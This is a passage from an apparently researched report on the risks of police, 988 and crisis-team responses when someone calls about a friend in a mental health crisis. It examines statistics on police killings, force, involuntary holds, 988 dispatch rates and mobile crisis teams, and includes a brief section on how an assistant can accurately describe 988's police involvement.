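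Most published figures measure either the share of fatal police shootings that were responses to a behavioral health call or the share of people killed by police who had a mental health problem. Sam Fischer, a Harvard researcher, told CBS News that 12 percent of fatal police shootings were responses to a behavioral health call, a result he had not yet published (*Harvard researchers investigate link between mental health crises and police shootings*, 2026). *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a federal report on 2023, found that 20.8 percent of people killed by police had a current diagnosed mental health problem. Ward and colleagues cite a study of fatal police shootings in 27 states, which found that 32 percent of those killed had mental health symptoms.

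| Source | Whom it counts | Share of the people police killed or shot |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Shot after a call about a suicidal or behavioral health crisis | 6% |
| Davis Vanguard | Killed after a report of erratic behavior or a crisis | 10% |
| CBS News | Fatally shot after a behavioral health call | 12% |
| Campaign Zero | Killed, with symptoms of a mental or behavioral health problem | 20% |
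| *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* | Killed, with a current diagnosis | 21% |
| Ward and colleagues | Shot, with symptoms or substance use | 23% |
| 27-state study cited by Ward and colleagues | Fatally shot, with symptoms | 32% |

Figures from California also fit the lower end. The California Department of Justice (2026) recorded 619 incidents in 2025 in which police used serious force, and at most 7 percent began with officers giving medical, mental health or welfare assistance.

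New Jersey seems to be an exception. Kane (2025), in *KIYC investigation finds nearly half of people killed in NJ police encounters*, reviewed every case in the state's force database since October 2020 and found an apparent mental health incident in a third of all uses of force and nearly half of the deadly ones. Yet according to Campaign Zero, New Jersey had the second-lowest rate of police killings of any state in 2025. Where police rarely kill people for other reasons, mental health crises can make up a large share of a small number of deaths, so a high share doesn't mean that a call is especially dangerous.

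### "11 times" and "16 times"

*Measuring disparities in police use of force and injury* (Laniyonu and Goff, 2021) found that people with serious mental illness were 11.6 times as likely as other residents to have police use force on them, and 10.7 times as likely to be injured. These figures are better supported than the other ratio often cited in arguments about police and mental illness.

Laniyonu and Goff collected 28,649 reports of force from nine police departments between 2011 and 2017, in which officers had noted whether the person seemed mentally impaired. To estimate how many residents had a serious mental illness, they worked out from a 2001 to 2003 national survey how such illness varied with age, poverty and other traits, then applied the pattern to census data for each area. They estimated that between 1.3 and 3.1 percent of residents had a serious mental illness, depending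 on the city, but people whom officers saw as mentally ill made up 17 percent of force cases on average. In six cities, they could also compare people within the same neighborhoods, which produced the figure of 11.6. The difference therefore isn't just a result of people with mental illness living in heavily policed areas.

The ratio compares residents, not encounters. Someone with a serious mental illness may experience more force because police meet him more often, because they are rougher when they do, or both. *Responding to crisis*, a paper on police attitudes, puts the share of police encounters that involve serious mental illness at about 10 percent. Combined with the 17 percent of force cases, that gives a ratio per encounter of

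(17 ÷ 10) ÷ (83 ÷ 90) ≈ 1.8.

Once they arrive, officers may be about twice as likely to use force on someone who is seriously ill, rather than 11 times as likely. This rough estimate combines figures from different places and years, but it comes closer to what a bystander needs to know.

Both ratios also depend on officers' judgment. The survey counted people as seriously ill only if they had a diagnosis that had lasted a year and severely limited their lives. Officers might also count someone who was only briefly in distress, which would make the ratios too high. Laniyonu and Goff think the ratios are too low, because earlier research suggests that officers miss mental illness more often than they see it where there is none. Their nine departments were not a random sample, so the result may not hold nationally.

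An older and much weaker claim is that people with untreated mental illness are 16 times as likely as others to be killed when police stop or approach them. It comes from *Overlooked in the Undercounted* (Fuller, Lamb and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Treatment Advocacy Center, which campaigns for more psychiatric treatment, including court-ordered treatment.

Fuller and colleagues began with an estimated 999 deaths in 2011 and about 36 million police contacts. They attributed 25 percent of the deaths to people with severe mental illness, typically untreated. They had no data on how many of the contacts involved such people, so they used the untreated share of the adult population, 2 percent. The number of deaths and contacts then cancels out:

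(25 ÷ 2) ÷ (75 ÷ 98) ≈ 16.

The result depends almost entirely on that 2 percent. Fuller and colleagues also write that people with severe mental illness generate at least one in ten calls for police service. If they accounted for 10 percent of contacts too, the ratio would fall to (25 ÷ 10) ÷ (75 ÷ 90), or 3. That 10 percent includes people in treatment, so the share for untreated people may be lower. At 5 percent, the ratio would be about 6. Like Laniyonu and Goff's figure, "16 times" compares risk among residents, although Fuller and colleagues present it as the extra risk in an encounter.

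### The risk per call

Neither ratio gives the chance that a particular call will end in a death. For that, the 116 deaths need a number of calls to go with them. Police1's *Most mental health crisis calls still answered by 911, not 988* reports IAED's estimate that emergency centers handled at least 24 million mental health crisis calls in 2023. Then

116 ÷ 24,000,000 ≈ 1 in 207,000.

The deaths are from 2025 and the calls are from 2023, but this matters little because the number of people killed by police fell only 4 percent between those years, from 1,248 to 1,202 by the same count.

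The number of calls is a bigger problem. Police1 doesn't explain how IAED arrived at 24 million. The 911 association NENA has long estimated that Americans make about 240 million 911 calls a year, so IAED may have taken a tenth of that. IAED also offers a script for these calls, which gives it a reason to prefer a large number. The number of calls can also exceed the number of police visits, because several people may phone about the same man, and a dispatcher may send only an ambulance or transfer the caller to 988. Someone deciding whether to send police to a friend needs the risk per police visit, which must be higher than the risk per call.

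The number of deaths is uncertain too. Using Campaign Zero's 231 deaths instead of 116 doubles the risk.

| Deaths in a year | Police visits in a year | Risk of death per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 116 | 24 million, if every call brought police | 1 in 207,000 |
| 231 | 24 million | 1 in 104,000 |
| 116 | 12 million, if half the calls did | 1 in 103,000 |
| 231 | 6 million, if a quarter did | 1 in 26,000 |

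The assumptions that half or a quarter of calls bring police are illustrations. Some of the 231 deaths followed calls about something else, which would not be among the 24 million, so the two rows that use the 231 deaths may overstate the risk. The true figure could lie outside the table's range, mainly because IAED's estimate could be far too high.

These are averages, and the risk varies a great deal from person to person. Of the 2,454 people with symptoms or substance use in Ward and colleagues' data, 81 percent had reportedly threatened or used violence against others. About half had a gun and a quarter had a knife. Only 10 percent, or 245 people over six years (about 41 a year), had shown only suicidal or self-harming behavior. They are the closest match in any of these counts to the friend in the example. If he is unarmed and has threatened nobody, his risk is probably well below the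 average, while a man holding a knife faces a much higher risk. Ward and colleagues' data can't show how much higher, because they include only people whom police shot. Race also affects the risk.

Among people shot by police, 67 percent of those with symptoms or substance use died, compared with 52 percent of the others. A clinician or other non-police responder was at the scene in only 1 percent of these cases.

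### Injuries, handcuffs and arrests

Police use non-fatal force on people in crisis far more often than they kill them, and these cases rarely reach the news. Reporters from MindSite News and students at Northwestern University asked the 100 largest American cities for their records of mental health calls and police use of force. In 16 cities, the records were good enough to match individual 911 calls with what officers did. The reporters found almost 5,000 incidents of non-fatal force there over roughly a decade, or 78 for each person in crisis whom police killed. In San Diego, police killed eight people in crisis from 2016 to 2022 and used non-fatal force on more than 1,500.

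If the ratio of 78 to 1 held nationally, the Post's average of 205 deaths a year would mean that police use non-fatal force on about 16,000 people a year, or about one person for every 1,500 of the 24 million calls. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates from 16 cities with incompatible records. Some cities counted handcuffing, showing a Taser or any physical contact as force, while others used narrower definitions. Some of the deaths also didn't start with a 911 call, whereas all the non-fatal cases did.

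Handcuffing alone must happen in more than 1 in 1,500 calls, since some of the cities didn't count it. If officers handcuff a man in front of his neighbors and drive him to a hospital, he may not appear in any force statistics, but he may well remember it and hesitate to tell a friend how he feels the next time.

*Responding to crisis* reports that 3 percent of all American police interactions in 2019 ended in arrest, and that a review of 85 studies found that 25 percent of people with serious mental illness are arrested. These figures don't show that a particular visit is eight times as likely to end in arrest, because the first is a share of encounters and the second is a share of people, some of whom meet police many times. A Massachusetts study provides better evidence. It followed users of public mental health services for more than nine years and found that they were between 1.6 and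 6 times as likely to be arrested as people of the same age and gender, depending on the type of offense. But it also measured arrests per person over years, not per police visit, and included arrests unrelated to a crisis.

In California, 71 percent of the 619 incidents of serious force in 2025 led to an arrest, though most of the incidents began with a suspected crime or suspicious activity. A welfare check can also end in a conviction, as William Case's did.

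### Involuntary holds

In January 2024, a Louisville yoga instructor named Kabira Yakini shut herself in her room after a bad day and said on Facebook Live that she wished she and her children could leave this earth. Someone who heard about it thought she was threatening to act on the wish and called 911. When officers came, she told them she was fine, then that her sister was on the way and the two of them would go to the hospital. According to MindSite News, three officers forced their way in, and her phone video shows one of them throwing her to the ground. She was out of the hospital by the next day. She says the encounter left her with depression.

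Much like the bystander in the example, the caller had alarming words to go on and no way to judge them. Louisville had a program that sends clinicians instead of police, but Yakini later learned that it couldn't take her case because someone else had made the 911 call.

There seems to be no national count of how many police visits end in a hold. The closest evidence is an early study of co-responder teams in Los Angeles, which Fuller and colleagues describe. The teams saw 101 people, most with severe illness and a high potential for violence. About four in five went to a hospital or jail, and since only 2 percent were arrested, most of those must have gone to a hospital. Some may have gone willingly, and they were probably in much worse condition than a friend who has sent one sad text. Still, the study suggests that police visits lead to a hospital far more often than to jail.

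The best recent evidence on whether a hold helps is discouraging. It comes from a 2025 study by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy of involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there is brought in for an emergency evaluation, a doctor decides whether to hold them. Some doctors hold people much more readily than others, and which doctor a person gets is largely a matter of chance. The researchers could therefore compare similar people who were held or released mainly because of who was on duty.

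The researchers looked at borderline cases, meaning people whom some of the doctors would have held and others would have released. Among them, being held more than doubled the probability of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. It also nearly doubled the probability of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that hospitalization disrupted people's work and housing, which may partly explain these results.

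The study covers one county, and its results don't apply to people so ill that every doctor would hold them. Everyone in it had already been taken to an evaluation, so it doesn't measure the effect of the police visit that may have brought them there. But someone whose friends know only that he sent a worrying text and went quiet could easily be a borderline case. The results undermine the common assumption that a hold is at worst an unpleasant way to keep a person safe.

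People who are held can also receive the ambulance and emergency room bills that 988 Lifeline warns about, even if they never asked for the care. Nobody seems to have measured how large these bills typically are after a welfare check.

### The risk if nobody goes

About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, more than 400 times the 116 whom police killed after crisis calls. These figures don't show how many suicides a police visit would have prevented, and many of the people who died by suicide gave no warning that anyone could have acted on. Measuring the benefit would require comparing people in similar danger whom police did and did not visit, and no such study seems to exist.

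Claims of lives saved usually come from the agencies involved. Police1 reports that a dispatch center in Hendricks County, Indiana, credits IAED's new script for suicidal callers with saving three lives. This may well be right, but no one can know what those callers would have done without it. Similarly, when officers find an injured man and call an ambulance, he might have died without them, or a relative might have found him ten minutes later.

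To prevent more deaths than they cause, police visits would have to stop 117 suicides a year if they cause 116 deaths. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of the national total. If they cause 231 deaths, the share is about half of 1 percent. Police very probably prevent that many, since some of these calls concern people who are already hurt or about to act.

The risk that police will kill the friend is therefore a weak reason to leave him without help when he may be dying. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will die tonight without help is 26 times the highest risk of a police killing in the table above. The decision is harder if he is armed, because both risks are higher.

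The risk of being injured, handcuffed or held unnecessarily is a better reason for caution than the risk of death, because these outcomes are much more common. It matters most when someone else, such as a neighbor with a key, could check on the person just as quickly.

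## How 988 works and when it sends the police

Someone worried about a friend can call 988 instead of 911 if they fear what armed officers might do at the friend's home. Most calls don't lead to a visit, but in a small share of cases the counselor asks 911 to send help, which may mean police.

### Reaching a counselor

A caller to 988 first hears a menu that offers the Veterans Crisis Line and a Spanish-language service. Callers who choose neither go to a local center. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the system has routed calls by the caller's approximate location since September 2024. It still routes texts by area code, but that should change by April 2027. It routes chats by the zip code the user enters in a short survey. If nobody at the local center answers within two minutes, the call moves to a national backup center, where counselors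 know less about local services. Texts and chats move after five minutes.

A bystander who lives far from the friend will therefore usually reach a center in the wrong place. Typing the friend's zip code into the chat survey might get around this, but local centers answered only 39 percent of chats in September 2025. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the average wait for calls stayed between 31 and 39 seconds, while in the worst months the average was more than four minutes for chats and more than twelve for texts, so calling 988 is better when a friend has stopped replying.

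GAO also reports that counselors answered about 90 percent of calls in September 2025, up from 83 percent in July 2022. The other callers hung up or lost the connection before anyone answered. Demand is still growing. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, counts 23.3 million calls, texts and chats from the launch to March 2026. Monthly totals have often been near or above 700,000 since late 2025. Twenty-six states answered at least 90 percent of their calls in-state in May 2026, up from eight before the launch. The District of Columbia had the lowest rate, at 62 percent.

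### What counselors must ask and try first

Every center in the 988 network must follow the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Counselors must ask about suicidal thoughts in the past few days and about any self-harm that day. The policy's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, suggests asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counselor assesses how much they want to die, whether they intend to act and are able to, and what might hold them back.

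The counselor then has to decide whether he is at imminent risk. The guide defines this as a "close temporal connection" between his present state and actions that could kill him, but doesn't give a number of hours. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, concedes that the definition needs to be more precise and that two counselors may judge the same person differently. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 network.

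Even when the risk is imminent, the counselor must look for the least invasive way to keep the caller safe. The caller might agree to let a relative stay with him, go to a hospital with someone he trusts, or see a crisis team. Talking is often enough. Drapeau describes a 2012 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues of 491 imminent-risk calls to eight centers. In 192 of them, counselors judged that the danger had fallen enough during the call that no rescue was needed.

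If he won't or can't take steps to stay safe, or if an attempt is already in progress, the counselor must request emergency services, even without his consent. A supervisor must be available at all hours and should ideally approve the request first. Supervisors review each case afterward to see whether something less invasive would have worked.

The request goes to a 911 center, where a dispatcher decides who responds. When 988 launched, counselors couldn't transfer a caller directly and had to relay the details, according to a Naylor Network newsletter for 911 staff. Hepburn's *911–988 Interoperability Requires Improved Tracking and Federal Framework* reports that NENA's newer standard sets out procedures for transfers in both directions.

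Counselors can't see a caller's exact location, and the location data that 988 uses to route calls is only approximate. But in "rare situations," according to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*, a counselor can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the phone. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) describes one method, in which the mobile provider puts the phone into an emergency mode that turns on GPS and other location sensors even if the owner had switched them off.

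After making the request, the center's staff have to check that responders reached the person. If they didn't, the guide suggests steps such as calling him, sending a crisis team, and asking police to keep checking until they know he is safe. A friend who was out for the evening could therefore get more than one visit.

### When the caller is a bystander

A counselor can't ask the required questions if the friend isn't on the line, so the policy tells centers to try to reach him directly. The guide suggests a three-way call with the bystander, which could work well if the friend is ignoring one person's messages but would talk to someone else. If he is in treatment, the counselor can set up a similar call with his therapist. The counselor may also ask whether the bystander can stay with the friend, remove anything dangerous, or take him to be evaluated. If the bystander can't do any of this,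 the counselor can look for someone else who can, such as the neighbor with the key.

The counselor will want the friend's contact details, and the bystander's own details and relationship to him. The guide recommends letting a bystander stay anonymous only in limited circumstances, such as when revealing who called could endanger someone.

The friend's address matters most. If 911 locates the phone that called 988, it will find the bystander, so responders may not know where to go unless the bystander provides the friend's address. The bystander can therefore discuss the situation with a counselor before deciding whether to share the address. But withholding it makes sense only while there is no sign that the friend is hurt.

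CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis care, reports that 988 centers in many communities are still not readily accessible to people calling about someone else. But a bystander who calls 911 may still reach a crisis counselor, in some places even after mentioning a weapon. Hepburn writes that Los Angeles County diverts some callers to a crisis center even when the person in crisis has a weapon, provided he is alone. In Houston, the manager of a similar program says that a weapon doesn't count as part of the crisis if nobody is wielding it or it can be put away.

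### How often 988 sends emergency responders

The best national figures come from Drapeau. Centers that reported the data answered 1,968,317 calls between October 2019 and September 2023, and had emergency responders sent in 38,759 cases, or 2.0 percent. The person had consented in 16,779 of these cases and had not in 16,402. In the other 5,578, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether there was consent. So between 0.8 and 1.1 percent of calls led to a dispatch without consent.

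These figures cover only calls, mostly from before 988 launched. Reporting was voluntary, and only 20 centers were still reporting by the last quarter. Dispatch rates also vary widely between centers, ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 percent of calls among four centers in 2007.

The average also hides how much depends on the counselor's judgment of risk.

| Calls | Period | Emergency responders |
|---|---|---|
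| All calls to reporting centers | October 2019 to September 2023 | 2% |
| Imminent risk, same centers | October 2019 to September 2023 | 59% |
| Imminent risk, caller is a bystander, eight centers | December 2016 to October 2018 | 58% |
| Imminent risk, caller is a bystander, 38 centers | October 2020 to September 2021 | 39% |
| Imminent risk, caller is a bystander, 163 centers | April to September 2021 | 48% |

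All of these figures come from Drapeau. The percentages for imminent risk are approximate, because centers reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately. Once a counselor thinks the friend may die very soon, there is about a one in two chance that someone goes to his door. In the study of eight centers, when someone contacted emergency services, it was the bystander rather than the counselor more than half the time.

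Drapeau concludes that calls from bystanders lead to a dispatch more often than other calls, but his tables support this only weakly. In both sets of figures from 2021, imminent-risk calls from bystanders had a lower dispatch rate than imminent-risk calls in general. He couldn't calculate a rate for all bystander calls because nobody had counted them. Adding the bystander calls that centers recorded as needing no rescue to those that led to one gives a rough total. Between 3 and 4 percent of that total ended in a dispatch, compared with between 2 and 3 percent of all calls. This estimate could easily be off, since centers left many calls out of these categories and may have counted others twice.

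Dispatches after bystander calls happened more often without the consent of the person in crisis than with it (493 to 334 at the 38 centers, and 1,316 to 744 at the 163 centers). This is to be expected when that person isn't part of the conversation.

None of these figures show how many people got police and how many got only paramedics. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), a survey of state mental health agencies, comes closest. In 2024, crisis centers contacted or dispatched law enforcement for an average of 1.4 percent of contacts in the 30 states that reported it, with a range from zero to 6 percent. Ambulance services went out for 1.2 percent of contacts in 27 states. But the survey combines 988 with other crisis lines, and the same visit could appear in both figures. 988 Lifeline's current guide also classes co-responder teams as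 mobile crisis care and not as first responders, so a joint visit from an officer and a clinician might not count as an emergency dispatch.

Even if only 1.4 percent of 700,000 monthly contacts led to a request for police, that would be almost 10,000 requests a month.

### Lynette Isbell's call

KFF Health News' *A call for comfort brought the police instead* describes a call that Lynette Isbell of Terre Haute, Indiana, made to a crisis line in April 2022, three months before 988 launched. She wanted to talk about her divorce, her empty nest and her parents' dementia. She didn't find the person who answered sympathetic and hung up. A hotline worker then phoned the sheriff's office and said Isbell was thinking of suicide, though Isbell says she never told the hotline that.

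Two officers found Isbell sitting on her back porch. They reported that she described several suicidal thoughts. Isbell says she was overwhelmed and had no plan to act. The officers handcuffed her at the squad car, in view of her neighbors, and took her to a hospital, which kept her overnight. Doctors wrote that she was not suicidal and that being in the hospital was making her anxiety worse. A psychiatrist found that she didn't meet the criteria for an involuntary hold. The hospital charged $12,772, and she eventually paid $1,400 of it herself.

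Isbell compared her experience to a game of telephone, in which her words changed as one person passed them to the next. Something similar can happen when a bystander calls about a friend, which adds another person to the chain. If the bystander reads the friend's text aloud instead of summarizing it, the counselor at least starts with the friend's own words.

It is unclear whether the current rules would have spared her. An Indiana official told KFF Health News that before 988 the state had no oversight of how individual crisis lines responded. The network replaced its 2011 rules on imminent risk in December 2022, and the present policy would require a supervisor to review a case like hers. But Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, quotes the activist and former crisis line director Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, who thinks the new policy is "not that different" in practice.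 When a caller hangs up, the counselor still can't work out a less invasive plan with them, and has to decide from a few minutes of conversation whether they are in danger.

### Lines that won't send anyone without consent

Some crisis lines promise not to call emergency services unless the caller agrees. Trans Lifeline, a hotline staffed by trans people for trans people, is the best-known American example. A bystander can check a line's current policy and then give its number to a friend who wants to talk but is afraid of the police.

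The main argument for the promise is that people will be more honest if they know what can't happen to them. In a 2023 Pew poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41 percent were concerned that using 988 would bring law enforcement, and 40 percent that it could force them into a hospital. (CBS News reports both figures from the same survey as about one in five.) A counselor who says that police "almost never" come may not reassure someone whom officers have handcuffed before. Only a line that rules out sending police can do that, and someone who trusts that promise may describe a suicide plan they would hide from 988.

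The argument against ending involuntary interventions is that someone who has already hurt himself may refuse an ambulance and die. Researchers who listened to calls to an earlier network in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Staff sent emergency services in only six of them and took no steps toward a rescue in ten. Drapeau writes that these findings prompted the network's rules on imminent risk. He told CBS News that he doubts 988 could end involuntary interventions entirely, because a caller with a medical injury needs a response.

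But in eight of those 33 cases the caller changed his mind about the attempt, so people can turn back even at that point. No study seems to have compared deaths among similar people who called lines with and without the promise. The promise probably does the most harm when someone is already injured and helps most when someone would otherwise call nobody. This is a reason to have both kinds of line, as long as callers know which one they are using. If a bystander's friend may be bleeding behind a locked door, a line that needs the friend's consent is the wrong one to call.

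### Suicide deaths since the launch

Vishal Patel and two colleagues published the strongest evidence that 988 saves lives in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that they used death records from 1999 until the launch to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide had earlier trends continued. They projected 39,901 deaths for July 2022 to December 2024, with a 95 percent interval of 38,924 to 40,878. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11 percent) lower.

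They ran several checks. Suicides among people 65 and older, who use 988 less, fell only 4.5 percent below projection. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly. England had no similar launch and no comparable fall in suicides among young people. Leaving the pandemic years out of the baseline made little difference.

The researchers also found that suicides among young people were 18.2 percent below projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146 percent) and 10.6 percent below in the ten where answered calls rose least (by 24 percent).

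This looks like a dose-response relationship, but it also suggests that 988 calls may explain only part of the decline. A straight line through those two points implies that a state with no increase in calls would still have had about 9 percent fewer deaths than projected. Two groups of states are weak evidence for a line, and call counts leave out texts and chats, which matter more for young people. Still, something besides the growth in calls seems to have lowered deaths nearly everywhere, or else the projection was too high. The suicide researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer also points out in Maxwell School's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that the use of 988 varies between states "in ways that are unlikely to be random." States that promoted it heavily may also have done more to prevent suicide in other ways.

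Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the researchers first saw only a slight effect across all ages, then found the larger decline after splitting the data by age. Examining more groups makes it more likely that one will show a large change by chance, although the narrow interval makes pure chance an unlikely explanation here. The launch also came with about $1.5 billion for centers and staff, and the study can't separate the effect of that funding from the effect of the new number.

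In a SAMHSA survey of 437 adults who had used 988, about 98 percent said the contact had helped and 88 percent said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes*. People with a bad experience like Isbell's may be less willing to take part in a survey. Neither the survey nor the *JAMA* study looked at people whose friends called on their behalf, so the benefit to them is unknown. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, since the counselor's first aim is to get the person in crisis on the line.

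### What an assistant can truthfully say about the police

988 counselors can send help without the person's agreement, and the 988 Lifeline's public statement lists police and sheriffs among the emergency services they may contact. An assistant is therefore wrong to say that 988 won't call the police or that it only sends help if the person agrees. But the great majority of calls don't bring officers to the door, and warning a bystander that a call will do so could scare them away from useful advice.

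If the bystander asks whether 988 will send someone, the assistant can accurately say that it usually doesn't. In records from 2019 to 2023, about 2 percent of calls led to a dispatch of emergency responders, who may include police. Roughly half of those dispatches were made without the person's consent. The assistant should add that the chance is far higher if the counselor concludes that the friend is about to act or has already hurt himself. Giving only the 2 percent figure would mislead someone whose friend has just described a plan for tonight.

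Anthropic's rule against categorical claims about the authorities permits all of this. Because national figures don't show what a particular center would do, the assistant can also suggest that the bystander ask the counselor at the start of the call what would make the center contact 911, and whether it could send a crisis team to the friend's address instead.

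## Crisis teams without police: where they exist and what they achieve

A 988 counselor may be unable to send a crisis team even after agreeing that someone needs one. NRI's *Mobile Crisis Teams, 2024* (2025) reports that in 17 states all 988 centers could dispatch teams, in 10 more some could, and in 18 none could. In those 18 states, a bystander who wants a team sent to a friend needs to call a different number.

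### How to reach a team, and who comes

The right number to call for a crisis team may belong to a county crisis line or a mental health provider. In 13 states, 911 centers also dispatch these teams. Minnesota requires this under Travis' Law, passed in 2021, but only where a team is available, according to the National Alliance on Mental Illness (2025).

Human Rights Watch describes how several local programs work, based partly on interviews that ended in early 2025. WVTF's *They help police with mental health calls* describes another program, in Bozeman, Montana.

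| Place | Who goes | Hours | How to reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego County | Clinician, case manager and peer | Around the clock | 988 or the county crisis line |
| Columbus, Ohio | Clinician and peer | Around the clock | 988 or a direct line |
| New Orleans | Mental health professional and peer | Around the clock | 911 |
| New Haven, Connecticut | Social worker and peer | 8 a.m. to 3 a.m. | 911 |
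| Denver | Clinician and a paramedic or emergency medical technician | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 911, the non-emergency line or a direct line |
| Oakland, California | Emergency medical technician and community worker | 6:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. | A direct line or email |
| Bozeman, Montana | Team that includes a licensed therapist | 12 hours a day | A direct call |

In New Orleans and New Haven, a bystander who wants a crisis team instead of police has to call 911. Denver has a direct line that also goes to the 911 dispatch center, but callers can ask for the team to come without police.

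WVTF's reporter followed the Bozeman team to a call much like the ones bystanders make. A family said a relative in a mental health crisis was walking in the snow without shoes and wouldn't come inside. On the way, the team looked up his police record and saw that some of his past encounters with officers had turned violent, but they went to the house anyway. He had gone back in by the time they arrived, so they spent half an hour helping the family plan how to keep him safe at home and arranged to follow up a few days later.

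Most visits seem to end without a trip to the hospital. States told NRI that teams resolved an average of 64 percent of cases during the visit, while 15 percent of people needed an emergency department. Only some states keep such records, and they may define "resolved" differently.

### Waiting times and calls that teams refuse

A crisis team can take much longer to arrive than the police. In Eugene, Oregon, the average wait was 64 minutes when a team went alone and 24 minutes when police went alone, according to *Mobile Crisis Response Teams Support Better Policing* (Davis, Norris and colleagues, 2026). The wait for a team was longer partly because its calls were less urgent and partly because it had few vans. States that set a target response time for their crisis teams allow anything from 30 minutes to almost three hours.

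Crisis teams usually won't go without police if there is a weapon or violence. Eugene's police guidelines barred the local team from going alone to any call involving a crime or a potentially dangerous situation. In Durham, North Carolina, unarmed teams handle welfare checks, but a clinician and a police officer respond together to suicide attempts, according to *What is the Best Response?* (Ba, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

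Some teams don't do welfare checks, including Mobile Crisis Services of Lane County, which covers Eugene. This matters more when a friend has stopped replying. In an opinion piece for Lookout Eugene-Springfield, the University of Oregon researchers Jennifer Linnaea and Claire Herbert quote a resident who called the team about someone in a park because they wanted to keep the police away. The staff asked whether the resident had called the police for a welfare check first.

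Crisis teams seldom need police once they arrive. In Eugene, dispatchers sent police after the team's arrival in at most 3.5 percent of its calls, and fewer than 1 percent of its calls ended in an arrest after a request for police. But these figures cover only calls that dispatchers had already judged safe enough for the team. If a caller describes a threat, a crisis line may send police instead. In *This Organization Proved There Was an Alternative to the Police*, Kaia Sand (2025) recalls that her staff at a Portland newspaper phoned a mental health crisis line about a man shouting homicidal threats and learned that police were on their way.

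### Where teams exist, and why the counts differ

In 2024, the 50 states and territories that answered NRI's survey all had crisis teams. Only 34 had them statewide, up from 24 in 2022, and 28 had them around the clock. NRI's wording leaves it unclear whether the other 22 had no teams working at night or had them only in some areas. The main obstacle was staffing, with 38 states saying they couldn't find enough workers.

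Counts of the teams vary. NRI's survey found 2,448, but its *Overview of the State Behavioral Health Crisis Services Continuum, 2024* (2025) gives 2,111 for the same year. WVTF cites a 2024 survey that found at least 1,800.

Much of the difference between these totals comes from how each source defines a team. Virginia reported 23 teams and California 462. Virginia spent $157.8 million, or almost $7 million per team, while the average across states was about $500,000 per team, so Virginia's "teams" are presumably whole programs that employ many crews. NRI's larger total also includes 365 teams that serve only children, and the teams in South Carolina, where every team goes out with police. Human Rights Watch's total of more than 150 is far lower because it counts police-free programs, not crews.

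The count also depends on the year. Brookings' *Paying the fair share* puts the number of states with statewide teams at 26. That falls between NRI's figures for 2022 and 2023, so it may be older than the 34.

Even a city with a team may rarely be able to send it. In 2024, people in Chicago made more than 250 calls a day to 911 about a possible mental health crisis, according to MindSite News, and police responded to most of them. The city's unarmed team worked from 10:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and covered only certain areas. In January 2025, Charlotta Pritchett called 911 shortly after 2 a.m. because her partner, Timothy Glaze, had a knife and wouldn't let her leave the bedroom. She lived outside the team's area, and its shift had ended ten hours earlier. Four officers came. Glaze walked toward them with the knife, and within seconds two officers shot him dead. Pritchett had never heard of the team,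 which might well have refused the call at any hour because of the knife.

### Whether teams do better or just get safer calls

A fair test of whether crisis teams reduce arrests and injuries has to estimate what would have happened on the same calls without a team. Supporters often point out how rarely the teams' calls end in either, but dispatchers may send the teams to safer calls. In Eugene, 14.5 percent of the 911 calls that only police answered ended in an arrest, compared with none of those answered only by the crisis team, which had no power to arrest anyone.

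#### Denver

Comparing whole areas of a city can avoid this problem, because it then doesn't matter who answered which call. Dee and Pyne did this in 2022 for Denver's Support Team Assisted Response (STAR) program, which began in June 2020. According to Davis and colleagues' summary of the study, police reports of the offenses STAR was meant to address, such as trespassing and disorderly conduct, fell by 34 percent more than they otherwise would have. Axios' *Study* (2022) reported a "dramatic difference" in low-level crime and costs.

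Some of the 34 percent drop may reflect less reporting rather than less crime, because police write the crime reports. If a clinician persuades a shouting man to go home, nobody files a report for disorderly conduct, but an officer might have filed one for the same behavior. Trespassing reports also can't show whether people with suicidal thoughts were safer.

#### Eugene

CAHOOTS (Crisis Assistance Helping Out on the Streets) started in Eugene in 1989 and became the model for many later programs, including Denver's. It sent a medic and a crisis worker in a van, both unarmed and out of uniform. New staff completed 500 hours of supervised field training. Wellness checks and calls about suicidal people made up an unusually large share of the teams' work.

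Davis and colleagues studied 911 calls in Eugene and neighboring Springfield from 2014 to 2021, as CAHOOTS expanded in five steps, adding hours in Eugene and starting work in Springfield. At each step, they compared the change in arrests in the city that gained the service with the change during the same hours in the other city. The types of calls didn't shift when the service expanded, so any difference in arrests should come from CAHOOTS.

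After an expansion, about 7.5 more of every 100 calls got a CAHOOTS team. The researchers' estimate implies that about 1.8 fewer of every 100 calls ended in an arrest. If the teams caused that whole drop, the effect per team visit is

1.8 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 0.24,

or 24 percentage points. The researchers estimate that 32 percent of these calls would have ended in an arrest without CAHOOTS, so the team cut the risk to about 8 percent.

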